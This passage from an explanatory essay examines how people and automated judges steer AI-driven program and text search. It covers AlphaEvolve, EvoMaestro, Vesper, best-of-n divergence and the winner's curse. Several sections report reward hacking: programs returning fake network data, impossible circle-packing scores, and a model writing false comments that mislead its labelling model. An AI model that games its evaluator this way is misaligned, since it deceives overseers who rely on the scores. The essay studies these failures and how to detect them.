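AlphaEvolve's interface includes a critique agent to help prevent this. The agent is a language model that checks the set-up before a run for patterns that have led to reward hacks. Bäuerle and colleagues report that it was effective at spotting common ones. Hacks still often emerged during the runs, and one participant said that often when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". This isn't surprising, since the agent works from a list of known problems, before the search has written any of the programs that will exploit the set-up. The researchers don't count how many hacks the agent caught or missed, and they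 say there is limited evidence that such tools work.

### Finding failures and keeping them from spreading

An expert can catch some exploits by looking at a program's output. For example, anyone who opened a schedule missing 297 transactions would see that it was incomplete. The mathematicians in the study seldom read the code, which could exceed 1,000 lines. They relied on score charts, pictures and the constructions themselves, and they often knew roughly what a plausible answer would look like.

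Looking at the output doesn't always reveal an exploit, though. In another problem that Oved and colleagues audited, programs had to plan cheap data transfers across a network. The evaluator calculated the cost from network data that each program returned, and some programs returned data with cheaper connections than the real ones. Their plans delivered all the data, and running them again gave the same false cost. The researchers found the exploit only by comparing the returned network with the original.

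Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe a more general method, which is to track measures that the search isn't optimising. They used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity to detect misuse. They would build an evaluator, do a small run, and check the candidates on separate measures. If those measures lagged behind the optimised score, they looked for the reason before starting a larger run. With this method, nobody needs to guess in advance how the search might exploit the evaluator. Their main run tried about 2,500 designs and closed roughly half of the gap in test error between the starting design and the best they thought possible.

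One cause of the lag was noise. The same probe design scores differently depending on the random numbers used to start its training, so a search through thousands of designs will pick out some that were merely lucky. These designs tend to be worse than their scores suggest, an effect called the winner's curse. Kramár and colleagues reduced it by training each design several times within the evaluator. In a different search, the evaluator counted missing responses as successes, and programs began to cause missing responses until the researchers changed the rule.

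Their prompts also had side effects. Late in the run, the best programs contained comments about ideas such as "Holographic Attention", which the researchers found hard to understand. They suspect these comments came from a prompt that asked the model for a crazy idea nobody else would think of.

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, a system in which a separate agent reads each candidate's code after scoring and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Vesper keeps candidates that the agent flags as exploits out of parent selection, so that later candidates don't build on them.

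Vesper was tested on packing 26 circles of any size into a square with sides of length 1, where the score is the sum of the radii and good solutions reach about 2.636. When OpenAI's gpt-5.2-codex wrote the programs, the checking agent flagged 7.8% of candidates in one version of the system and 16.6% in another, which let agents consult a database of past attempts. It flagged none when the smaller gpt-5.1-codex-mini wrote the programs. Without the check, the larger model's runs recorded scores above 10 billion, which is impossible because the square's area limits the sum of the radii to about 2.9.

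Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models hack more, and that checking improved the larger model's results. The first conclusion is plausible, but it rests on two models, one task and two runs per condition. Their scores don't really support the conclusion about checking. After they discarded every score above 3, the larger model's unchecked runs reached 2.63599 in both versions, while its checked runs reached 2.63599 and 2.63110. The smaller model produced no hacks, and checking made its results slightly worse because the checks used tokens that could have gone toward generating more candidates.

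So on this task, a one-line rule against impossible scores did about as well as a second agent. The second agent should be more useful where nobody knows what score is impossible, or where an exploit raises the score only a little. But its verdicts are a model's judgements, and the paper doesn't report how often they were wrong.

### Intervening while the search runs

EvoMaestro, an interface by Liang and colleagues, lets an expert steer the search while it runs. The expert can use Suggest or Merge to add an idea that the model hasn't produced, which a better evaluator can't do, and Ban to rule out a poor direction. For Suggest, a language model proposes an instruction that the expert can edit or ignore. The search can run without pausing (Auto mode), pause between rounds (Wait) or produce one candidate at a time (Manual).

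For Merge, EvoMaestro recommends partners by combining how well a program scores with how different it is from the one the expert has selected. By default, difference gets 60% of the weight and quality 40%, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A program with a quality of 0.5 and a difference of 0.8 gets 0.68, so it ranks above one with a quality of 0.9 and a difference of 0.3, which gets 0.54. The formula doesn't measure whether the two approaches would work well together, so the expert has to judge that.

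EvoMaestro also flags candidates for a closer look, by default those that score at least 15% higher than their parent. A flag only highlights the candidate on the screen and doesn't affect its score or its chance of becoming a parent.

Liang and colleagues demonstrate this with one expert, who worked for about 16 hours over seven days. He was a doctoral student in theoretical computer science and a co-author of the paper. His task, taken from a programming contest, was to route traffic through a large computing cluster while limiting congestion and making few changes to the connections. Each program had 50 seconds to run.

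The system produced the first 92 candidates on its own. The expert inspected the best ones and saw that none had used more than 20 of its 50 seconds. He used Suggest to tell the model to keep searching until just before the time limit, and the score rose from 44,000 to 44,500. He then noticed that a weaker program, number 65, used a method that might complement the leader's, and merged the two programs. Elsewhere, he banned a program whose lineage had become more complicated with little benefit.

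| Stage | Candidate | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best after the automatic start | 91 | 44,000 |
| After Suggest (use the full time limit) | 94 | 44,500 |
| After Merge (91 with 65) | 99 | 45,000 |
| Best at the end, after more than 200 candidates | 144 | 45,800 |

Both interventions were followed by immediate gains, and it is easy to see why the first would work. But there was no second run without the expert, so nobody knows what the search would have reached if it had continued without him. He could have put his best suggestion in the problem statement on the first day, as with the mathematicians' revisions, had he known that the programs would stop early. Neither gain would have been flagged, since the threshold is 15% and they were improvements of about 1% and 2% over candidate 91. That threshold is more likely to pick out programs with weak parents, or reward hacks, than small improvements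 to the best programs.

Liang and colleagues also ran a comparison with 12 people, three of whom had taken part in the interviews that shaped the design. Each person used EvoMaestro on one task and the existing web interface of ShinkaEvolve, another program-evolution system, on a different one. The ShinkaEvolve interface shows a search but doesn't let users steer it, so participants using it only wrote down what they would have done. Participants then rated both interfaces on a seven-point scale.

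The effect size in the table is Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a random rating of EvoMaestro is higher than a random rating of the other interface, minus the chance that it is lower. A value of 0 means no difference, and 1 means that every EvoMaestro rating was higher than every rating of the other interface.

| What participants rated | EvoMaestro (median) | ShinkaEvolve (median) | Effect size |
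|---|---|---|---|
| Helps with the tasks | 7 | 5 | 0.694 |
| Organises information clearly | 7 | 5 | 0.639 |
| Helps locate unusual candidates | 7 | 5 | 0.521 |
| Helps compare candidates | 6 | 5 | 0.486 |
| Easy to use | 6 | 4.5 | 0.472 |
| Shows how the population evolves | 6 | 5 | 0.451 |
| Shows the strategies of different branches | 6 | 5 | 0.403 |
| Shows each candidate's algorithm | 6 | 5 | 0.368 |
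| Overall workload (lower is better) | 3.08 | 4.25 | −0.417 |

Participants in the comparison rated how well they understood the search and how much work it took them. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison did not measure the quality of the programs the search found. All eight ratings favour EvoMaestro, but only the first would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for testing eight items. Participants felt less frustrated and less rushed with EvoMaestro, but reported about the same effort.

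People can also feel that they understand a search without understanding it. In one task, participants looked for candidates that exploited weaknesses in the evaluator. The number of exploits they found would have been a good test of their understanding, but the paper reports only ratings and comments. The most popular feature was a chat assistant that explains the code, and its explanations can be plausible but wrong.

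### Why this works less well for text

An evaluator gives the expert firmer control than picking favourites does. When the housing officer picks a draft, the system has to infer her reasons, and later drafts can still omit the deadline. If an evaluator scores any letter without the words "30 days" as zero, no such letter can be selected, however many the model writes. The rule also stays the same in every round, and a colleague can read it and object to it.

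Experts' control extends only to what a program can check reliably. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) makes the general point that a reliable evaluator gives strong grounds for accepting a result, but that needing one limits the method to fields that have one. Bäuerle and colleagues likewise expect tools that produce ordinary language to "face a more challenging task", because programs are easier to validate automatically.

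The officer could still automate part of the job. A program can check that a letter fits on one page and contains "1 April", "30 days" and "14 days". This check would have caught the missing right to a review in the first round, but it would also pass a letter that states "You no longer have 14 days to ask for a review". It uses words as a proxy for meaning, much as Bérczi's early experiments used a hash as a proxy for the network. Bérczi could replace the hash with an exact comparison, but nobody has an exact test for whether a tenant will understand a letter correctly.

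She could ask a language model to judge the meaning, but a search can exploit a model's mistakes too. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an evolutionary search over text that came to favour candidates its scoring model misclassified. A judge that compared candidates was less prone to this problem.

For the letter, it probably makes the most sense to split the work between a program and the officer. Bérczi requires candidates to meet certain conditions, then uses softer measures to rank those that do. Similarly, the officer could have a program reject drafts that lack the required dates, then choose among the rest herself. She should check only complete drafts, or let the model repair a draft that fails. Without either precaution, the program would have rejected draft 5 in the first round, and she would never have seen the opening she liked.

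## How much of the result does the reviewer's choice determine?

The housing officer determines very little of the letter's wording when she picks drafts. Her picks can still make the letter much better, or make it slightly worse in every round while she believes it is improving. The outcome depends mostly on how well she can tell good drafts from bad ones and on which drafts she sees.

### Counting the information in a choice

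A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Three such questions are enough to identify one draft out of eight, so a pick among eight drafts conveys at most 3 bits. In general, a pick among N candidates conveys at most log2 N bits. For other kinds of choice, N is the number of possible answers, which is 28 for choosing two drafts out of eight and 40,320 for ranking all eight.

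| What the officer does | Most information it can convey |
|---|---|
| Picks one draft of eight | 3 bits |
| Picks two drafts of eight | 4.8 bits |
| Picks one draft of eight in each of five rounds | 15 bits |
| Ranks eight drafts | 15.3 bits |
| Types a 15-word instruction | about 75 bits |
| Writes a 250-word letter herself | about 1,250 bits |

The last two rows assume 5 bits per word, as if the writer chose each word from 32 equally likely options. This is a round figure, and a formulaic letter would take fewer bits per word.

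A predictable pick conveys less than the maximum. If everyone expects the officer to choose draft 5 half the time and each of the others 1 time in 14, her pick conveys 2.4 bits on average. The limits assume that the system learns nothing except the pick. A "none of these" button would raise the limit for one round to 3.2 bits, and a typed comment could raise it far more if the model follows it.

*Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) turns this kind of count into a percentage. It measures how surprising the finished text is to a language model with and without the person's input. The human contribution is the reduction in surprise divided by the original surprise. If the letter's surprise is 1,250 bits without the officer's prompt and 750 bits with it, her contribution is 500 out of 1,250, or 40%.

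In real conversations with ChatGPT, one request to edit a text scored 93% on this measure and one request for creative writing scored 16%. Xie and colleagues also asked annotators which text in each of 1,500 pairs had more human input, and the annotators' answers matched the measure's scores for 96% of the pairs. The test was fairly easy because the researchers had left out pairs with similar scores.

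The measure counts only what a person puts into the prompt, and Xie and colleagues warn that selecting and editing may also be significant creative work. But counting the officer's picks would barely change her percentage. Choosing from eight drafts can make any particular letter at most eight times as likely, so each pick adds at most 3 bits. Five picks would raise her contribution from 40% to at most 41.2%.

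But a small share of the information can make a large difference to the quality. Whether the letter mentions the right to a review is roughly one bit, yet it could matter more to a tenant than all the other wording together. The model supplies the grammar and the polite phrases, which take up most of the bits and are much the same in every draft.

*Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a short message can affect a search. Over 34 days, AI agents ran 4,550 experiments for a contest to predict how human cells respond when a gene is suppressed. One researcher, who steered them with a few short messages a day, noticed that one of the six measures in the official score had stayed at zero in every entry. That measure gave zero to any error above a threshold, so reducing an error that stayed above the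 threshold did not improve it.

The agents then made the raw error a separate goal. The campaign's largest gain came three days later and lifted the entry from 508th to 291st place out of 1,458 teams. It is unclear exactly how much of the gain the researcher's observation caused, because the agents also rescaled their local scores in the same revision and there was no second campaign without the message. The observation fits in one sentence, but the researcher could not have conveyed it by picking a favourite entry, because it was about the scoring.

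### How far selection moves the output

If someone picks among eight drafts of a letter by rolling an eight-sided die, each roll conveys 3 bits, but the chosen letters are no different from those the model writes when asked once. Measuring the effect of selection therefore requires comparing the chosen letters with letters the model writes without selection.

The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It compares each letter's probability with selection to its probability without selection by dividing the first by the second. The divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio over the letters that selection produces. Natural logarithms give the result in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

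For best-of-n sampling, where a perfectly consistent judge picks the best of n independent drafts, the usual formula is:

divergence = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The formula comes from placing every possible letter on a scale u from 0 to 1, where a letter at 0.9 is better than 90% of what the model writes. Picking the best of n drafts multiplies the probability of a letter at position u by n × u^(n−1). With eight drafts, the best letters become eight times as likely, and a letter in the middle becomes one-sixteenth as likely. Averaging the logarithm of this factor gives the formula.

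For eight drafts, the result is 2.08 − 0.875, or about 1.20 nats (1.7 bits). The other 1.3 of the officer's 3 bits only identify the best draft's position in the list.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proved that this formula is an upper bound, though many papers treat it as exact. It is accurate when the model almost never writes the same draft twice and the judge has no ties. More precisely, the error is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the model's most likely output. If no single letter has a probability above one in a million, the error for eight drafts is at most about 0.0001 nats, so the formula works well for whole letters.

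The formula fails when there are few possible outputs. In an example from Beirami and colleagues, a model produces one of two answers with equal probability, and the judge prefers one of them. With eight attempts, the judge selects the preferred answer 255 times out of 256. The true divergence is 0.67 nats and can never exceed 0.69, while the formula gives 1.20 and keeps growing with n. The same can happen when the officer chooses among whole letters. If half the drafts state the deadline, and she checks only for that and then picks at random, she also moves the output by 0.67 nats.

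Beirami and colleagues also proved that the best of n drafts beats a fresh draft at most n/(n + 1) of the time, which is 89% for eight drafts. If there are no ties, a ninth draft has a one-in-nine chance of being the best of all nine, so the best of the first eight beats it the other eight times in nine.

The divergence does not depend on whether the reviewer chooses well. It is the same for a reviewer who always picks the worst of eight letters as for one who always picks the best.

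### What happens when the reviewer misjudges

Animal breeders have a formula for selection with an imperfect measure. A cow that gives a lot of milk may have good genes, or it may have had good feed, and only the genes pass to its calves. The breeder's equation, usually written R = h²S, multiplies the advantage of the selected parents by the share of the variation that is heritable. For a reviewer it becomes:

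true gain = reliability × apparent gain

Both gains compare the chosen draft with the average draft in the batch. Reliability is the share of the variation in the reviewer's judgements that comes from real differences between drafts. The rest is noise from causes such as tiredness or a phrase that happened to please her.

Suppose the true quality of the drafts has a standard deviation of 1 and her reliability is 0.4. Noise in her judgments raises the standard deviation of the quality she perceives to about 1.58. The best of eight values from a bell curve is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so her favourite looks 2.25 better than the average draft but is really 0.90 better. A perfect judge's favourite would be 1.42 better on average.

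| Procedure | Apparent gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge, 8 drafts | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| Reliability 0.4, 8 drafts | 2.25 | 0.90 |
| Reliability 0.4, 16 drafts | 2.79 | 1.12 |
| Reliability 0.4, 8 drafts judged twice and averaged | 1.88 | 1.08 |

So a fairly unreliable reviewer still gets almost two thirds of the possible benefit, but she thinks she has gained two and a half times as much as she has, an error known as the winner's curse. Showing her more drafts increases the true gain, but increases the overstatement even more. Having her judge the same eight drafts twice gives nearly the same true gain with about half the overstatement, provided her mistakes on the second reading are independent of those on the first, though they probably aren't entirely independent.

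The equation doesn't cover a mistake she makes every time. If she always overlooks the right to a review, a second reading won't help. The reliability of 0.4 is only an illustration, and a real officer might be much more reliable when checking a deadline than when judging tone.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the overstatement in loops where language models rewrote their own instructions. In each round, the model wrote four new versions of the current instruction. The loop kept the best one if it scored higher than the current one on a small set of test questions, which stayed the same in every round. The researchers also tested the instructions on 600 questions not used for selection.

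In the main experiment, with 16 questions for selection, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on those questions than on the 600 others. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Scores on the selection questions can rise even when the instruction has not improved. When a newer model started from an instruction that was already good, loops with 16 questions showed gains of 12.5 and 14.1 points on two classification tasks, while accuracy on the other questions changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points.

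A larger test set didn't always lead to better instructions. Using 256 questions raised a small model's real gain from 13.7 to 24.2 points on one classification task, but made no clear difference on school mathematics problems. Hu and Tang also tried several stricter rules for accepting a new instruction, and none did better over whole runs than keeping whichever instruction scored higher.

These loops used a set of test questions to select outputs, so applying the results to people is an inference. Like a small test set, a reviewer brings the same biases to every round. If the officer likes short sentences, five rounds of selection will favour them whether or not tenants find the letter clearer. Unlike a test set, she may notice her preference and correct for it. The experiments give no basis for guessing how large the overstatement would be for her.

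Hu and Tang's remedy carries over more easily. They scored the first and current instructions on 64 fresh questions, which removed the average bias, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points. To find out whether the later rounds helped, the officer could give her first pick and her final letter to a colleague who hasn't seen any drafts, without saying which is which. The colleague's judgement would be noisy too, but the noise wouldn't favour the final letter.

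Hu and Tang also found that after the first rewrite, only 4 to 39% of new instructions were better than the one they came from. This matters for anyone who, like the officer, must pick a new draft every round. Suppose the eight variations on a letter are on average 1 unit worse than their parent. The officer's pick is 0.90 better than that average, so the letter gets 0.10 worse, though to her it seems to have improved by 1.25. She could avoid some of this if the shortlist included the parent, but with this much noise she would still often replace it. Hu and Tang used fairly small models, and a stronger one may write fewer variations that are worse than the parent.

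### Who fills the shortlist

The calculations so far take the eight drafts as given. If the model writes 200 drafts and a program shows the officer eight of them, identifying the final letter among the 200 takes 7.6 bits. The program settles 4.6 of those bits, more than half, by narrowing the 200 drafts to eight before the officer reads any, and her choice settles the other 3.

The effect on a particular sentence can be much larger. Suppose 30 of the 200 drafts mention the right to a review. A random shortlist of eight has about a 73% chance of including at least one of them. If the program prefers short letters, and the extra paragraph makes those 30 the longest, the chance is zero, and the officer can't choose a letter that mentions the right.

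A shortlist can also make her choice meaningless even if it leaves out no good letters. Someone who wants a particular letter to win can show it beside seven clumsy ones. She can choose any of the eight, but her choice is so predictable that it conveys almost no information. Eight near-copies have a similar effect, because the tenants get nearly the same letter whichever she picks.

Even a text that the model can write may be hard for a person to get. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, divide the shortfall between the best imaginable output and what the user actually gets into two parts:

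- the producibility gap, between the best imaginable output and the best one the model can produce
- the steerability gap, between the best one the model can produce and the one the user gets

To measure the second gap alone, they showed people an image that a model had made and asked them to reproduce it by writing prompts for the same model. This guaranteed that the model could produce the image. Across ten image models, with five attempts per person, independent raters found the results unsatisfactory 60% of the time. Results were no better in a smaller study with headlines, where raters were very satisfied with only 17% of them, although a rule against using words that appeared only in the target made the task harder. The language models were from around 2024, and current ones may well be easier to steer.

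Vafa and colleagues then let people steer by choosing between images. After a first prompt, the system showed two variations of the current image, and the user picked one or kept the current image. Each choice conveys at most 1.6 bits, far less than a rewritten prompt, but in a study with 500 people, choosing brought users more than twice as far towards the target as rewriting prompts did. Evidently, giving the system more information did not help people much when the model responded poorly to it.

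That result depended partly on how the system chose its suggestions. The best version used a policy, trained on simulated users, that adjusted how bold the changes were depending on the round and whether the user had just accepted a suggestion. A simpler version varied the image at random. The table shows the average increase in similarity to the target, measured by a program.

| How users steered | Images from ordinary captions | Geometric tile patterns |
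|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt | 0.025 | 0.029 |
| Choosing among random variations | 0.040 | 0.053 |
| Choosing among variations from the trained policy | 0.053 | 0.072 |

People did the same thing in the last two rows, and only the method of filling the shortlist differed. The difference in results could easily be chance for ordinary images and is somewhat clearer for tiles. The policy was designed to help users reach their own target, but a policy with a different aim could use the same technique to lead them somewhere else.

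### What repeated selection adds

If one careful pick from forty drafts works as well as picking from eight in each of five rounds, the officer gains nothing by letting her early picks shape the later drafts. In the comparison by Oved and colleagues, independent attempts nearly matched evolutionary search on every task except the Heilbronn problem when both used the same number of tokens. The last doubling of the number of independent attempts did not improve the result on circle packing, and improved it by at most 3.6% on any other task.

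How much the officer's choice determines the result depends on how much the later drafts still differ. In the next table, her first-round reliability is again 0.4, and the noise in her judgements stays constant. The calculation treats quality as a single number that follows a bell curve, and the gains are averages.

| Procedure, with forty drafts in total | True gain |
|---|---|
| One pick from forty independent drafts | 1.37 |
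| Five rounds of eight, later drafts vary half as much as the first eight | 1.98 |
| Five rounds of eight, later drafts vary 0.3 times as much | 1.31 |
| Five rounds of eight, later drafts vary half as much and average 0.2 worse than their parent | 1.18 |

In the third row, later drafts differ so little compared with the noise that the reviewer's reliability drops from 0.4 to about 0.06. Each of the four later rounds adds only about 0.10, compared with 0.90 for the first. With the same drafts, a perfect judge would gain 3.13 from five rounds and 2.16 from a single pick. Repeated rounds therefore work better for a judge who can detect small differences. Scoring programs often can, which may be one reason long evolutionary runs suit mathematics better than letters.

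Using several rounds can also move the letter further from what the model usually writes. One pick from forty moves the output by at most 2.7 nats. Five rounds, each with one pick from eight, can move it by up to 6.0 nats relative to the same five rounds with random picks. This could help if the officer wants something the model rarely writes, but it could do harm if her picks are mostly noise or repeat the same mistake.

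Running the same loop with random picks and comparing the letters would directly test what her picks contribute. Vafa and colleagues ran a similar check on their image prompts by having a language model rewrite each person's first prompt without seeing the target or any of the images. With as many attempts as the person, the model achieved 52% of the person's improvement from first attempt to best. With 20 attempts, it achieved 87%. Much of the improvement that looked like skilled steering therefore came from making several attempts and keeping the best.

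Random rewards in training offer a more extreme example. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, took a partly trained language model and trained it further on arithmetic problems, rewarding its answers at random. Its accuracy started at 13.5% and rose by an average of 26.8 points over eight runs, mainly because of very large gains in four of them. The rewards contained no information about which answers were right, so the improvement must have come from the model and the questions. For some other versions of the model, random rewards lowered average accuracy. Random picks among letters don't train the model, so there is no reason to expect a similar jump from them. But the result is a good reason to compare the reviewer's choices with random picks before crediting the reviewer with all of an improvement.

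### Control that people feel

People's sense of control can differ from their actual influence on a search. In *Investigating Positive and Negative Qualities of Human-in-the-Loop Optimization...*, Chan, Dudley and colleagues (2022) studied both the results of a search and how it felt to take part. Forty novice designers had to tune a method for touching distant objects in virtual reality so that it was both fast and accurate. The method had four settings, which controlled how far the virtual hand reached and how the controller vibrated.

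Half of the designers moved sliders and tested whatever they liked for up to an hour. For the other half, an optimiser proposed forty designs one after another, and the designer tested each by touching 36 targets. The designer then chose three final designs from those that no other design beat on both speed and accuracy. There were only 3.3 of these on average, so the designer often had little choice.

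| Measure | Designer in charge | Optimiser in charge | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overshoot past the target | 2.2 cm | 1.5 cm | yes |
| Time to touch a target | 1,120 ms | 1,185 ms | no |
| Time spent designing | 52 minutes | 78 minutes | not tested |
| Mental demand | 14.9 | 8.4 | yes |
| Effort | 24.9 | 13.7 | yes |
| Expressiveness | 44.9 | 23.0 | yes |

Designers led by the optimiser also gave much lower ratings for agency (how far they felt they were conducting the design) and for ownership of the result. They were about as satisfied with and confident in their designs as the other group.

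The optimiser explored a wider range of settings, which probably explains part of its advantage in accuracy. Practice may explain some of the rest, because the researchers measured the final designs on the designers themselves. By then, each designer in the optimiser group had touched 1,440 targets in formal tests, against about 450 in the slider group. The slider group also did many informal tests, so the real difference in practice is unknown.

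These designers had a lot of influence on the search, because the optimiser based its proposals on how quickly and accurately they touched the targets, but they couldn't use that influence deliberately. One wanted a particular setting reduced and had no way to ask for it. Two did not feel responsible for the outcome, because "the AI took the lead and should take the responsibility". Another felt some ownership because "the AI cannot go on designing without me working out those trials". The housing officer has more deliberate control than the designers because she makes every pick on purpose, but she can't ask for a particular sentence unless the system accepts instructions.

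A later study suggests that people lose less of their sense of agency if they can intervene. In *Cooperative Design Optimization through Natural Language Interaction*, Niwa, Koyama and colleagues (2025) built an optimiser that takes requests in ordinary language, such as asking to explore larger fonts. In each round, it generates eight candidate settings. A language model picks the one that best fits the request and explains why. The designer can then accept that setting, change it with sliders or make another request.

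According to the project page for *Cooperative Design Optimization through Natural Language Interaction*, 18 people with experience in interface design tried the paper's system, full manual control, and an optimiser that decided everything. They reported more agency with the paper's system than with the optimiser alone, which agrees with the earlier result that people felt less in control when an optimiser worked alone. In a second study, the paper's system performed as well as an older one in which designers ruled out ranges of settings by hand, and it took less mental effort.

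A typed request in this system can only affect which of eight candidates comes next, so it has at most 3 bits of influence on that choice, the same as the officer's pick. The sliders don't have this limit. Participants had the request box, the sliders and the written explanations, so their ratings don't show whether they would have felt in control with the request box alone.

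## What changes when a model judges in the reviewer's place?

When a model does the judging, the housing officer can search through far more drafts than she could read. At 250 words a minute, she needs about 40 minutes to read forty one-page letters. If the system wrote 200 drafts in each of five rounds, she would need almost 17 hours to read them all, and she would tire long before finishing.

Designers have four main ways to save her effort, which they often combine. Each of them takes different decisions away from her.

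| Way of saving effort | What the officer still does | What she no longer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Judging a subset | picks from a shortlist | which drafts reach the shortlist |
| Preference model | makes enough choices to fit the model | which of two unread drafts is better |
| LLM judge with written criteria | writes the request or the criteria | whether a given draft meets them |
| Checkpoints | steps in every few rounds | which drafts survive in between |

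### Reading nine candidates out of a hundred

Quiroz, Louis and colleagues (2009), in *Reducing User Fatigue in Interactive Genetic Algorithms by Evaluation of Population Subsets*, describe a program that holds 100 candidates and shows the user nine, from which the user picks one favourite. The program guesses the user's opinion of every other candidate simply by scoring its similarity to that favourite, then uses the scores to breed the next round.

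Quiroz and colleagues tested this on an artificial problem called Onemax, in which each candidate is a string of 100 zeros and ones and the goal is to have as many ones as possible. A program stood in for the user and always picked the string with the most ones. After 20 picks, the string it picked had 70 ones on average. An ordinary interactive search did about equally well, but its user had to evaluate all ten candidates in each of 20 rounds. Quiroz and colleagues count the 20 picks as 20 evaluations, a tenth of the 200 in the ordinary search.

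The saving is much smaller for a user who has to read the candidates. Picking one favourite out of nine means reading all nine, so 20 picks require reading 180 candidates instead of 200. Asking the user less often helped more. When the program ran five rounds between picks, guided throughout by the last favourite, the same number of picks produced about 76 or 77 ones.

Similarity to a favourite is a crude measure of quality. If the favourite has 55 ones, a perfect string of 100 ones differs from it in 45 places and scores only 55 out of 100, while a near-copy of the favourite scores almost 100. The search still improves because each new pick replaces the favourite used for comparison. But if the officer picks draft 5, which leaves out the right to a review, unread drafts will score well for sharing any of its features, including that omission.

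It also matters which nine candidates the user sees. When the simulated user made no mistakes and picked in every round, showing the nine highest-scoring candidates worked best. With moderate errors and five rounds between picks, showing nine random candidates led to 72 ones, while showing the nine highest-scoring led to 67. The highest-scoring candidates all resemble the last favourite, so a user who has made a bad pick sees few alternatives to it. With large errors, every version ended at roughly 60 to 65 ones, not far above the 57 or so expected from the best of nine random strings. An officer who is unsure of her judgement should therefore probably ask for a varied shortlist, even though it will contain some worse letters.

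### Describing a quality instead of computing it

An LLM judge can score drafts the officer never sees, using a description of what she wants. *Evolution without an Oracle* presents a system of this kind called MADE (Multi-Agent Decomposed Evolution), which turns a vague request into a checklist. It works as follows:

1. A language model splits the request into requirements that have a yes-or-no answer.
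2. A second model writes four candidates.
3. A judge model marks each requirement as met or unmet, and comments on what to fix. A candidate's score is the share of requirements it meets.
4. The best candidate survives unchanged, and the top half become parents. The writing model revises them using the judge's comments.

The last two steps repeat for up to three rounds. In the experiments, which used models that are now old, GPT-4.1 nano wrote the candidates and the stronger GPT-4o judged them.

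Suppose the system splits the officer's request into five requirements: the start date, the 30-day deadline, the right to a review, a length of one page and a friendly tone. A letter that lacks only the right to a review scores 0.8, the same as one that lacks only the friendly tone, because the formula gives every requirement the same weight. The officer would never treat these faults as equal. She also doesn't write the checklist, so if her request doesn't mention the right to a review, the checklist may not include it.

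The method improved the main score on all four benchmarks:

| Task | Compared with | Comparison score | MADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software projects, requirements met | the best of three existing systems | 39.9% | 61.9% |
| Hard instructions, all constraints met | one attempt by the writing model | 72% | 95% |
| Reasoning, planning and similar tasks, out of 5 | one attempt by the writing model | 4.28 | 4.90 |
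| Charts, out of 100 | one attempt by GPT-4.1 mini | 46.2 | 59.9 |

The judge model that guided the search also gave the scores in the last two rows. These results show that the search can raise that judge's scores, which could happen even if the answers did not improve. Some of the gain over a single attempt may also come from making several attempts.

The software result is more informative, but the first candidates already met 48.5% of the requirements, so evolution added only 13.4 points. The share of fully solved projects was 3.6% before evolution and 1.8% after it, compared with 5.5% for one of the existing systems. These percentages probably represent one to three projects, so they aren't good evidence of a decline. Still, evolution met many more requirements without completing more projects.

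*Evolution without an Oracle* also tests whether the judge gives the same chart similar scores when the image is slightly distorted or the judge's answers are more random. The scores mostly agree, at about 0.9 where 1 is perfect. But a judge can score consistently and still overlook the missing right to a review every time. The paper reports no test in which people judged the results.

In *PrefPO*, a person writes the criteria in ordinary language and supplies a starting prompt. In each round, a language model compares the outputs of two prompts, chooses the better one and explains what is wrong with the other. The system then uses that explanation to rewrite the losing prompt and adds the new version to the population of prompts.

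The judge in *PrefPO* sees only the outputs, so flattering descriptions inside a prompt can't influence it. *AI Finds A Way* reports a case where such descriptions misled a model. In a search for varied programming puzzles, the writing model added comments falsely claiming that a puzzle needed certain skills, and the labelling model copied those claims. The researchers fixed the problem by hiding the comments. A draft letter that opens with "Here is a clear, friendly letter covering every legal point" could mislead a judge in the same way, so the system should remove such remarks before judging.

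Hiding the prompts didn't prevent some of them from satisfying the criteria without fulfilling their purpose. On 148 instruction-following tasks, a separate language model flagged this problem in 37% of the prompts from *PrefPO* and 86% of those from TextGrad, an older method that succeeded on slightly more of the tasks (84.5% against 82.4%). The exact percentages are uncertain because a model made these judgements too, but they suggest that an officer who writes good criteria still needs to read some of the letters that pass.

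### Bringing the person back at checkpoints

A checkpoint lets the officer correct the search without reading every round. Its value depends on what she can change when she gets there.

For the master's thesis *LLM as scheduler* at Leiden University, Chen (2026) built a system that evolves high-intensity interval workouts. Each round, the system compares the current workout with one new version. A computed score, a person or a language model can determine which one it keeps. A fourth, hybrid mode uses the score in most rounds and a person's choice every few rounds. Chen never compared the four modes, so the thesis doesn't show which produces the best workouts.

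The thesis compares the computed score with people's opinions. The score, based partly on a language model's predictions of heart rate and power output, was 0.890 for one workout and 0.387 for another. Nine people tried both, and their average rating for overall quality was 7.6 out of 10 for each. Three people rated the first workout higher, three rated the second higher, and three rated them equally. When Chen recalculated the score from the participants' ratings and measured heart rates, the first workout scored 0.786 and the second 0.769. Chen takes the unchanged order as a sign that the score captures real differences, but the gap had shrunk from 0.50 to 0.02. Two workouts are too few to show how often the score is wrong, but a search guided by it would have rejected the second workout by a wide margin, even though people liked it just as much on average.

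Such a mistake would be hard to correct in the hybrid mode. At a checkpoint, the person chooses between the current workout, usually selected by its score, and one new version. She can't bring back a workout rejected for its score three rounds earlier. A checkpoint would give her more control if the system kept some rejected workouts and let her restart from one.

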